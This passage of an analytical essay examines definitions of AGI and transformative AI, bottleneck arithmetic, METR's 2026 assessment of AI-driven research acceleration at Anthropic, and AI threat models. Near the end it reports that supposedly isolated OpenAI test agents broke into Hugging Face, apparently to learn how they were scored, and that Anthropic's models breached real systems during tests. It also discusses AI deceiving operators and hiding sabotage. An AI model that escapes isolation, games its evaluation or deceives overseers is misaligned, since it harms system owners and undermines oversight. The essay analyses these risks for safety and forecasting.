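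The chart doesn't show consciousness or likeness to the brain, even as rates. Two systems could have the same ability profile even if only one had experiences. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that nobody knows how to measure consciousness in a machine, and that knowing more about it wouldn't change how well the machine does any task. This is a good reason to leave consciousness off a chart of abilities, though it could still matter a great deal for how people ought to treat AI.

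The table lists the definitions roughly in order of level, with the two that set no level at the end.

| Definition | Breadth | Level | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | nearly any information task | competent, but with many errors | can take on new tasks from instructions |
| Legg's minimal AGI | all typical cognitive tasks | typical person | people can't find a weak point in months of searching |
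| Competent AGI, on the Levels of AGI grid | most cognitive tasks | median skilled adult | can learn new skills |
| *A Definition of AGI* | all ten broad abilities | well-educated adult | none |
| OpenAI's charter | most economically valuable work | better than humans, without saying which | highly autonomous |
| AI Impacts' survey definition | every task | better than human workers | unaided, and cheaper than human workers |
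| METR | vast majority of non-physical work | expert | can complete projects that last months |
| Hassabis | all human cognitive abilities, and physical ones | the best people in history | can learn in any domain |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | virtually all domains of interest | far above humans | none |
| Genewein and colleagues' superintelligence | virtually all tasks | above large groups of experts | perhaps ten times as fast |
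| Chollet and ARC Prize | a range of tasks | none | learns as efficiently as people |
| Searle's strong AI | none | none | has a mind |

### Human-level at everything

AI Impacts points out that if "human-level AI" has to be at least as good as a person at every skill, the first system to qualify will be much better than people at many of them, even though the phrase suggests a system about as able as a person. The system doesn't qualify until its last ability reaches human level, and the others can keep improving in the meantime. If ten abilities reach that level one after another, a year apart, the first will have had nine more years to improve by the time the last one gets there.

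Some abilities can't keep improving, since a system that counts four mugs correctly can't count them any better. But many can, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, even under the weaker "most tasks" definition, because current models already are. The curve for a system that has only just qualified as AGI would therefore run well to the right of the human level, which a single point in the middle of the chart would not show.

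AI Impacts considered a looser meaning, under which a machine is human-level if it can compete with a person overall, even if it is superhuman at some skills and lacks others. But companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, so under this meaning even a microscope might count as superhuman. AI Impacts kept the stricter meaning, but warned that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine meets that standard.

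### Is "AGI" still a useful term?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in a 2026 essay that it is time to stop using the term "AGI". The differences between its definitions once seemed unlikely to matter much. If AI had progressed smoothly, say from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, it might have met them all at about the same time. But AI's abilities are so uneven that it may meet some definitions long before others.

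She compares AGI to a cloud of related points. When AGI was a distant prospect, referring to the whole cloud was precise enough, and the term usefully contrasted general systems with the narrow ones of the early 2000s. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. Three people can discuss AGI while one means a current chatbot with tools, another means AI that could run civilization by itself, and the third means a conscious copy of the human brain.

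Legg's forecast of three to six years between minimal and full AGI is a modest example of such a gap. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a much larger one from surveys of experts, whose median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. These sound like nearly the same achievement, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording of the questions. The surveys therefore show how much wording can affect a forecast, but they are weak evidence of a real gap between the milestones.

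Toner would have people name the milestone they expect to change things. Her suggestions are:

- fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to a rapid increase in AI ability
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply its energy or chips
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

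Automating AI research and self-sufficiency are far apart on the chart, because automating AI research requires a limited range of abilities at a very high level, while self-sufficiency requires great breadth, including physical work. Adaptability is close to rate of learning, which is Chollet's measure of intelligence. Consciousness isn't on the chart.

Toner accepts the word "superintelligence" for people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. The word is also vague, but it describes something still far enough from today's systems to indicate a clear direction. One commenter had already seen misleading definitions of it and doubted it would stay useful. For radical change, Toner prefers concrete pictures, such as a civilization whose energy output grows tenfold every year.

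Morris and colleagues defended the term AGI in their January 2026 paper on jaggedness. They treat AGI as a floor, the level a system reaches on nearly everything, and its best abilities are spikes above that floor. They think the floor matters because spikes are less likely to have large effects without it. For example, a system that is brilliant at mathematics may have little effect if it can hardly remember or plan.

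They also accept much of Toner's concern. An uneven system could transform society long before its weakest abilities reach the level required for AGI, which could surprise anyone tracking only those abilities. A system can also be human-level on average without having strengths and weaknesses that resemble a human's.

The floor is a useful idea, but calling it AGI doesn't remove the confusion. Two people could agree that AGI is a floor and still disagree about whether a system has reached it, because they haven't settled which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. If they settle on, say, 90% of the tasks on a published list at the level of the median skilled adult, anyone can check a system's curve against that point. In most conversations nobody will specify all that, so Toner's advice to name the milestone seems better.

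## Where transformative AI falls

Toner advises naming the milestone that would change things. The term "transformative AI" goes further by referring only to the change, without specifying human-level ability, a list of tasks or a group of people to compare the AI with.

### From revolutions to growth rates

The comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who defined transformative AI in 2016. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a chapter of the online textbook AI Safety Atlas, gives his definition, which requires a transition at least as significant as those two. The definition doesn't specify how quickly the transition must happen. Farming took thousands of years to spread, so AI that remade society over two centuries would qualify if the definition is read literally, though few people who use the term have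 that in mind.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put a number on the definition in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report from 2020. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold rise. By analogy, she defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, or 20% to 30% a year instead of 2% to 3%. The economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in about three years at 25%. According to AISafety.info, one example she gave is a "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs.

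Her growth figure assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. Her definition therefore depends partly on what the software could do, while Karnofsky's depends on what actually happens. If companies took fifty years to adopt a program that could raise growth to 25%, it might be transformative by her definition decades before it was by his.

Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone pointed out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people were using "transformative AI" for changes of very different sizes. They proposed three grades, all of which require practically irreversible change. Narrowly transformative AI changes mainly one part of society, such as warfare or education. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI has effects on the scale of the agricultural and industrial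 revolutions, so Karnofsky's definition matches only this grade. A system that changed only warfare could meet the lowest grade even if it were near the bottom of the two-axis chart.

### Why the definition covers a region

An exact definition of AGI is a single point on the chart, but a definition by effects covers more than one, because different combinations of level and breadth could have equally large effects. A system that did most office work passably might change the economy as much as one that did only scientific research but did it brilliantly. The first would be high on the chart and towards the left, and the second would be lower and further right.

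The boundary of the transformative AI region also depends on factors the chart leaves out. Two systems with the same abilities sit at the same point even if one costs $1 an hour to run and the other costs $1,000, yet the cheaper one could be transformative while the other has little effect. A new law or a chip shortage could also move the boundary without any change in AI.

The Atlas gives two examples of systems that might qualify as transformative AI. One outperforms 60% of people on half of cognitive tasks, chosen for their economic importance. The other outperforms 99% of people on a fifth of cognitive tasks, chosen because they are critical. These figures are illustrative guesses, and CeSIA doesn't support them with measurements or calculations.

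If "people" means everyone alive rather than skilled adults, the first example is a much lower standard than it sounds. Even a very poor translator from Finnish outperforms far more than 60% of humanity.

### The bottleneck calculation

A simple calculation gives some idea of how much breadth a system needs. Suppose a company takes 100 days to develop a product and spends 20 of them on design. An AI that did the design instantly would cut the total to 80 days, so the company would develop products 1.25 times as fast. No further improvement in the AI's design ability could shorten the remaining 80 days.

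More generally, if AI speeds up a share *f* of a process by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. The figures below illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates for any real process.

| Share sped up (*f*) | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
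| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

Making half of a process 100 times faster shortens it by the same amount as making 99% of it twice as fast. Past a certain point, then, extra breadth helps far more than extra speed on the same tasks.

On this arithmetic, neither of the Atlas's systems would be transformative if its tasks were spread evenly over the economy. A system that does a fifth of the work can raise output by at most 25%, which the world economy gains in seven or eight years at 3% growth. One that does half of the work can at most double output, which takes about 23 years at the same rate. Counting physical work lowers both limits. If physical work takes up 40% of working time, a system that does half of the cognitive tasks does only 30% of all work, and can raise output to at most 1.43 times its original level instead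 of doubling it.

AI that can do only a fifth of cognitive tasks could still be transformative if those tasks were concentrated in one important process. If they made up 90% of that process, automating them could make it run up to ten times as fast. A narrow system is therefore transformative only if it covers nearly all of a very important process.

A system's position on the chart doesn't determine *s*, since a percentile measures how well the system works but not how fast or cheaply. A million copies of a program slightly better than the median person might speed up a process more than a single copy of a program better than every expert.

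The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. In practice, they often change the work to make more use of whatever has become easier to do. For most processes, a speed-up is a one-off gain. A factory that runs twice as fast makes twice as many shoes, but its output doesn't keep doubling. Research is different, because each discovery can add to what the economy produces from then on, and some discoveries make further research easier.

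### Automating research

This is why Karnofsky singled out research as a route to transformative AI. In a series of blog posts, he described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. AISafety.info summarizes his thesis as saying that AI able to automate human research and development would be enough for explosive effects, even if it didn't count as AGI. It could be very bad at comedy or childcare, for example. But PASTA would still need a broad range of abilities, since much of science involves working in laboratories, going on field trips and dealing with broken machines.

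AI R&D automation, in which AI does the research and engineering that produces better AI, is a narrower candidate. Most of this work is done on computers, and it produces AI that is better at the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 essay about a forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, describes this feedback loop. An early coding assistant might do 1% of the work of creating a new AI, a later one 5% or 50%, and an AGI all of it. By the bottleneck formula, the first three shares could make the work at most 1.01, 1.05 and 2 times as fast, so nearly all of the possible acceleration comes after AI has taken over half the job.

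*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four parts: choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing the code, where AI has made the most obvious progress. AI can also predict which of two research ideas will do better on a benchmark, in some cases more accurately than human experts. There is less evidence about AI's ability to supervise a large training run, where researchers rely on rules of thumb and step in when something goes wrong.

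Coding at the AI company Anthropic is a real example to which the formula can be applied. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures lines of code and not their quality. If engineers used to spend half their time coding and now do that work eight times as fast, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1.78 times.

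METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, got a higher answer from the same figures. In a July note, METR (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, under every standard economic model it tried. One of these, Cobb–Douglas, raises each input to the power of its share and multiplies the results. With half of the time spent on coding, eight times as much code gives 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8 times the output. The answer is higher because this model lets people shift towards whatever work has become faster, for example by running five versions of an experiment instead of arguing about which one to run. The model also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If the new code were twice as wordy, the real increase in code would be fourfold and output would only double.

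The bottleneck and Cobb–Douglas models differ modestly at today's speeds but far more at higher ones. If AI made coding a thousand times as productive, the bottleneck model would give a gain of 2 and Cobb–Douglas a gain of about 32. Forecasts of what automated research would do depend heavily on which model is closer to the truth, and we can't tell which is closer from an eightfold rise in code.

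### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a real company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI.

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR had unusually wide access. According to a long extract in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, this included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and internal documents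 about research AI had done by itself. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and the interviews did not cover certain topics.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. The investigators compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

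| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier published figure, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

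On the main estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) doesn't explain this. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current increase in pace to AI, though this figure is very uncertain.

AI was mostly helping human researchers rather than replacing them. METR reports that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though staff saw "signs of life". In informal polls, people who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same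 as the company's. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk.

Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. By the bottleneck formula, this would happen if AI sped up about 55% of the process twelvefold and left the rest unchanged. The rest might be time spent waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and wasn't confident in that finding.

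### How far to trust the doubling

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, which they did. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show others how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, which is some reassurance, though it comes from the company under investigation.

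The published part of the argument also has weak points. The estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the higher figure is the better estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant despite these problems, but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

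Lewis's objection to unequal units matters here too, so "twice the pace" is strictly a statement about AECI points per month.

The share of the acceleration due to AI is the least certain number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier acceleration of 90%, in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length. So a new training method can nearly double the rate of progress without much help from AI systems doing research. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the report, explains that they can't account for how long it has lasted. That is a reasonable argument for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, but it doesn't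 justify a figure as precise as 80%, and most of the reasoning behind that figure isn't public.

METR's staff did not all agree. Most of those on the project came to believe in the doubling, although they had reason to doubt it beforehand. The reason, according to uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, is that research brings diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably take a remarkable increase in something else.

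Cotra, who now works at METR, drew a stronger conclusion. She interprets her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy to mean that the company has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which 80,000 Hours describes as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. The central estimate of about 2 supports her only narrowly, since it is right at the threshold, and counting only AI's own part of the gain would put the pace at about 1.8. The investigators were more cautious in a separate review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

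A doubling at one company is a much smaller change than an industrial revolution. It matters for transformative AI mostly as a sign of how fast models may move up and to the right on the chart. It doesn't show whether better models would then transform anything outside the company.

### The case for slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, which depends on how quickly people and organizations change their habits. For example, factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners rearranged the buildings and the work to suit the motors.

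Law and physical work can cause delays that no level of AI ability removes. A hospital can't replace its doctors with an AI that diagnoses better if the law requires a doctor. A drug that takes five years to affect a disease needs at least five years of trials to show that it works, however quickly AI designed it. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those are trials, instant design and paperwork would make development at most 1.67 times as fast. Davidson's model predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. This was a forecast of ability, so actual use could take longer. Astral Codex Ten points out that even a very clever AI can't do plumbing without a robot body.

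Whether a system counts as transformative can depend on how quickly people adopt it. Suppose an AI would double the world's output once everyone was using it. If adoption took three years, the AI would add about 26% a year to growth, which is in Cotra's range. If adoption took thirty years, it would add about 2.3% a year, which is less than the world's current growth rate.

The slow view is a strong argument against predictions that the economy will surge soon after AI reaches some level, but it is much weaker as a prediction about AI research. A company that builds an AI researcher can start using it the same day, needs nobody's approval and has staff who are keen to try it. The company does need chips, and Chan and colleagues accept that limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could slow progress, though they think at least some speed-up is plausible.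 METR's estimate suggests that these obstacles hadn't prevented a large gain by October 2026.

More capable AI may also spread faster. An electric motor needed a new factory, but Cotra's virtual professional could join a company much as a remote employee does, with an email account and a list of tasks. It could learn the company's procedures from the staff handbook and do some of the reorganizing itself. Liability, trust and managers who don't want to lose their departments would still slow adoption, but the history of motors is a poor guide to how long it would take.

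### Evidence that would decide between them

Researchers could usefully measure how long most firms take to start using AI for a task after it first matches skilled adults at that task. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that this delay should stay long even as AI's level rises. If the delay shrank from ten years to one as systems became easier to deploy and supervise, the comparison with electricity would look wrong. Researchers would have to compare similar occupations, because programmers adopt new software far more readily than hospitals do.

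It would also help to measure finished products instead of activity, because activity can grow much more than results do. At Anthropic, code output rose eightfold while progress roughly doubled. Outside AI, the measures could include approved drugs, completed buildings and output per hour worked. If these rose sharply within a few years of a rise in AI's level, that would be evidence against slow diffusion. Evidence for it would be many more drafts, designs and candidate molecules without such a rise.

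Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures to track inside AI companies, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and what share of research spending goes to computers rather than people. They also recommend experiments that compare people working with and without AI. Researchers could use such figures to judge which model of bottlenecks is more accurate. If AI took over nearly all coding and the pace stayed near 2, that would suggest that the parts AI can't do are holding everything else back. A pace that kept rising while people still did those parts by hand would suggest that researchers can work around them. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the investigation midway.

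World economic growth would be the most direct test of Cotra's definition, but it would rise too late to be much use as a warning. It could stay at 3% for years while AI research sped up, and by the time it reached 20%, the systems responsible would already be in use worldwide.

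## Where the main threat models begin

World economic growth would rise too late to give much warning, so people who worry about AI usually start from a particular danger and ask what abilities a system would need to cause it. It would rarely need every ability a person has. *A Definition of AGI* also lists other strategically important types of AI, some of which could arrive before or after AGI.

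### Five kinds of dangerous AI

The paper defines each type in one sentence without specifying breadth or level, so the last three columns of this table are rough interpretations of what each type would need.

| Type | What it can do | Breadth | Level | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | narrow: parts of biology | leading specialist | low, if people do the laboratory work |
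| Cyberwarfare AI | plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids, banks or defence networks | narrow: software, networks and planning | expert | moderate to high |
| Self-sustaining AI | keep running indefinitely, gain resources and defend itself | wide | perhaps only that of a competent adult | full |
| Recursive AI | do all the work of producing much better AI, without people | moderate: everything AI research involves | leading researcher | full |
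| Replacement AI | do almost every task better and more cheaply than people | nearly total, including physical work | above human workers | high for most jobs |

Pandemic AI and cyberwarfare AI belong towards the bottom right of the chart, because each needs a few abilities at a very high level. Taken literally, the definition of pandemic AI includes laboratory work, a physical ability that the same paper leaves out of AGI. An AI that only advised people in a laboratory would fall short of the definition but might be just as dangerous.

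Self-sustaining AI is unusual because it may not need a very high level of ability. A computer worm already spreads and survives without help, though it can't earn money or get round an unfamiliar defence. A system that did those things about as well as a competent adult might last a long time, since it could copy itself and try again. But it would need breadth to cope with whatever came up. It could still buy electricity and rent computers from people, so it would need less ability than the self-sufficient AI on Toner's list of milestones.

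Recursive AI is the extreme case of AI R&D automation. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

Replacement AI is the only one of the five that clearly requires more breadth than AGI, since it includes physical tasks. In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues hypothesize that it could arrive rather suddenly. In their account, an uneven system tends to complement people because it leaves them plenty to do where it is weak. A smooth system might have little effect on jobs while it is more expensive than people, then replace them wholesale once it becomes cheaper.

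### Why a danger covers a range of breadths

Two systems with the same breadth at expert level may be expert at different things, and only one of them may have the abilities that a particular danger requires. On a chart based on 20 abilities, a danger that requires expert level on three of them could begin at a breadth of 15%, if a system's first three expert abilities were those three. It could also be absent at 95%, if the one ability below expert level was among the three.

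If a system gained its expert abilities in random order, the chance that it had all three would depend on its breadth like this:

| Abilities at expert level | Breadth | Chance of having all three | Chance of having two particular ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 1.8% | 7.9% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 19% | 35% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 72% | 81% |

The last column applies to an attacker who can supply one of the three abilities himself. At a breadth of 30%, his help makes the danger more than four times as likely. Dangers that involve a human attacker can therefore begin lower on the chart than dangers in which the AI acts alone.

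In practice, developers work very hard on coding, so dangers that depend on software will probably come sooner than these figures suggest, and dangers that depend on laboratory work may come later. The chart can show the range in which a danger might begin, but somebody still has to test the particular abilities.

### Risks tied to levels of AGI

Researchers have proposed at least three general accounts of how risk varies over such a chart. In their 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues assigned risks to the rows of the Levels of AGI grid. They thought most harm from narrow systems, and from general ones below the Expert level, would come from what people did with them, by accident or on purpose. They expected economic disruption and job losses at the Expert level, but also fewer mistakes by the AI. They thought the most extreme risks were most likely at the Exceptional level and above, where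 an AI that outperforms its operators at many tasks might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal.

They also described six steps of autonomy, from no AI to a fully independent agent, each with its own risks. People who use AI as a tool may lose skills, and people who consult it may trust it too much or fall for manipulation aimed at them. If AI leads the work while people assist, many people could lose their jobs. For independent agents, they list misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and the concentration of power. In their view, greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but owners can still choose to allow less.

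They expected independent agents to become workable only at the Exceptional level or above, which now looks doubtful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

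The break-in does not refute Morris and colleagues' account. They wrote about where extreme risks were most likely to emerge, and the break-in was not an existential catastrophe. A disaster that a system below the Expert level caused on its own initiative would count heavily against their account, as would years of safe operation by independent agents at the Exceptional level.

A more basic weakness is that the grid's ratings miss peaks in ability. A system could have every ability that a cyberattack requires and still be rated Emerging.

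### Spikes above a rising floor

In the 2026 paper, which shares two authors with the earlier one, Morris and colleagues address this weakness by placing the danger in spikes above a high enough floor. Planning a major attack takes reasoning and knowledge of the field as well as one outstanding skill. They leave open whether a Competent floor with the wrong spikes could bring risks that people used to expect only from higher levels.

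Morris and colleagues also think that a rise in an AI system's minimum ability across tasks gives warning, because a system that is better at everything is a better base for developing dangerous specialities. They would track both this minimum and spikes in particular abilities, whereas AI companies' safety policies mostly cover only the spikes.

Whether the floor gives warning depends on how one measures it. The lowest score was zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it gave no warning. But the level reached on eight of the ten abilities rose between the two models, which would have been a useful signal.

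On this account, uneven ability, or jaggedness, may raise some risks and lower others. A system that is very strong in science but has little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences, so unevenness could raise the risk of accidents and misuse. But an uneven system may also need people's help in its weak areas, which could lower the risk that it escapes human control. Both claims are plausible, but almost any incident would fit one or the other, so the account is hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance which danger they mean. The researchers call for studies of how measures of jaggedness relate to real harm.

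The claim about warning is easier to test. Researchers could take a series of past models and check whether each model's floor helped predict the next model's dangerous abilities, beyond what the trend in those abilities already predicted. If it didn't, companies would lose little by ignoring the floor. A catastrophe enabled by a narrow program with almost no general ability would also be evidence against the account, although its defenders could reply that the program's users had supplied the general ability it lacked.

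### Autonomy as a third axis

The physicist Anthony Aguirre adds a third axis, autonomy, or independence of action. He describes AGI as combining autonomy with generality, which corresponds to breadth, and intelligence, or competence at cognitive tasks, which corresponds to level. On his website, Keep the Future Human, he argues that nobody should build systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent until it is possible to guarantee that they are secure.

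With three axes the chart becomes a cube, and the greatest danger is in the corner where skill, breadth and independence are all high. AlphaFold is far from that corner because it has great skill but little breadth or independence. A self-driving car is independent, but only within a narrow field. A chatbot that only answers questions is broad and fairly capable but has little independence.

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a high bar for the dangerous corner of the chart. Full AGI must do roughly all human intellectual work at or above expert level, act autonomously and learn efficiently. Aguirre asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of combined in one tireless worker. In a hospital, such a system could diagnose patients, run trials and schedule staff. A criminal gang could use it to hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of victims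 at once.

He instead favours "tool AI", which combines narrow systems with general ones at about human level, under guaranteed control. This is the most practical part of his account because developers can give a broad model fewer permissions, even though they can't easily make it narrow again.

Permissions are only part of autonomy, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, but acted with far more independence than OpenAI had given them. A chart with this third axis should therefore show how independently a system could act if it tried, perhaps next to how independently its owner allows it to act.

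The best evidence against Aguirre would be a catastrophe that needed only one or two of the three properties. Pandemic AI is an obvious candidate, since a malicious group could use an expert system with little generality and hardly any autonomy. He doesn't deny that such systems are dangerous, so a single case wouldn't refute him, but he would be refuted if most serious harm came from people misusing narrow tools. His account would also look weaker if systems with all three properties ran for years without escaping control.

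For misuse, the idea of spikes above a sufficient floor seems the most useful of the three accounts, because it focuses on the specific abilities an attacker lacks. For loss of control, Aguirre's third axis captures something that level and breadth cannot. The 2023 account is the easiest to apply, but an overall rating is too coarse to show when either danger begins.

### The narrowest set of abilities

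Vaintrob approached the same problem by looking for the narrowest set of abilities that tracks risk, ideally one where risk grew roughly in a straight line as AI improved. If Lewis is right that scores have no equal units, the straight-line criterion must be dropped, because stretching the scale would bend the line. It would still be possible to test whether two systems with the same abilities in the set are about equally dangerous, whatever else they can do, since that doesn't depend on units.

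Her first candidate, everything that AI research and development requires, fails this test for present dangers, because two systems could be equally good at AI research while only one of them was a leading expert on pathogens. Skill at AI research is probably a better guide to the risk from next year's models. Anthropic justifies its focus on AI research partly on the grounds that faster progress in AI could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

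Her second candidate, long-range planning together with technical skill, covers cyberattacks and most of AI research. It covers little of persuasion, and it covers biology only if "technical skill" includes biology, but then the set is no longer very narrow.

The commenter who doubted that superhuman coding was enough said planning and deception were missing. Planning hardly separates his view from hers, because nobody can run a months-long research project without it. Deception matters more, but mainly when the AI itself causes the harm. For example, an AI sabotaging its developer's next model would have to hide what it was doing. But even without deception, an AI that did excellent research for its owners could still give them a dangerous technology, or speed up progress until nobody could keep track of it.

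A workable set would probably need technical skill, planning, and the ability to act without being noticed, with biology tested separately.

### Removing a single ability

All this assumes that the dangerous abilities can vary independently of the rest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, provides some evidence on this. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from training to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

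The filtered model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor. This is probably because hacking depends mostly on abilities the model learns anyway, such as understanding code and working through a long problem. Someone who is excellent at both can work out a lot about attacks without having read about them.

The same numbers can be read more favourably to Moonshot. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and if the extra failures were on the hardest tasks, the filter may have removed more of the danger than the score suggests. The result also comes from one model on one test, and a more thorough filter might have done better. Still, it is evidence against the hope that a developer can build a broad, highly capable model and leave out a single dangerous spike in ability.

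Going the other way should be easier, since a developer can build a specialist without building a generalist. Vaintrob's suggestion that a narrow superhuman tool might reduce risk relies on this. She didn't think general models below human level improved safety much.

Such a tool would have to help defenders more than attackers. A program that finds software flaws helps both, and who gains depends on whether the software's owners get it first and how quickly they can repair the flaws. A program that checks whether code is free of certain flaws is a better candidate, because an attacker gains little from learning that a system is secure. The tool would also have to arrive in time. If general models match it within a few months, as they have with coding, a narrow tool gives little protection unless people have already used it to fix flaws.

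### Where the companies draw their lines

In their safety policies, the leading companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and plan stronger protections for models that cross them. The table simplifies the main thresholds. Anthropic's come from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it began rewriting in 2026, and Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

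| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons; separately, replaces a rare specialist in developing new ones | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats; Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one | helps people with low or medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
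| Cyberattacks | no separate threshold | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without guidance at each step | helps enough with major attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
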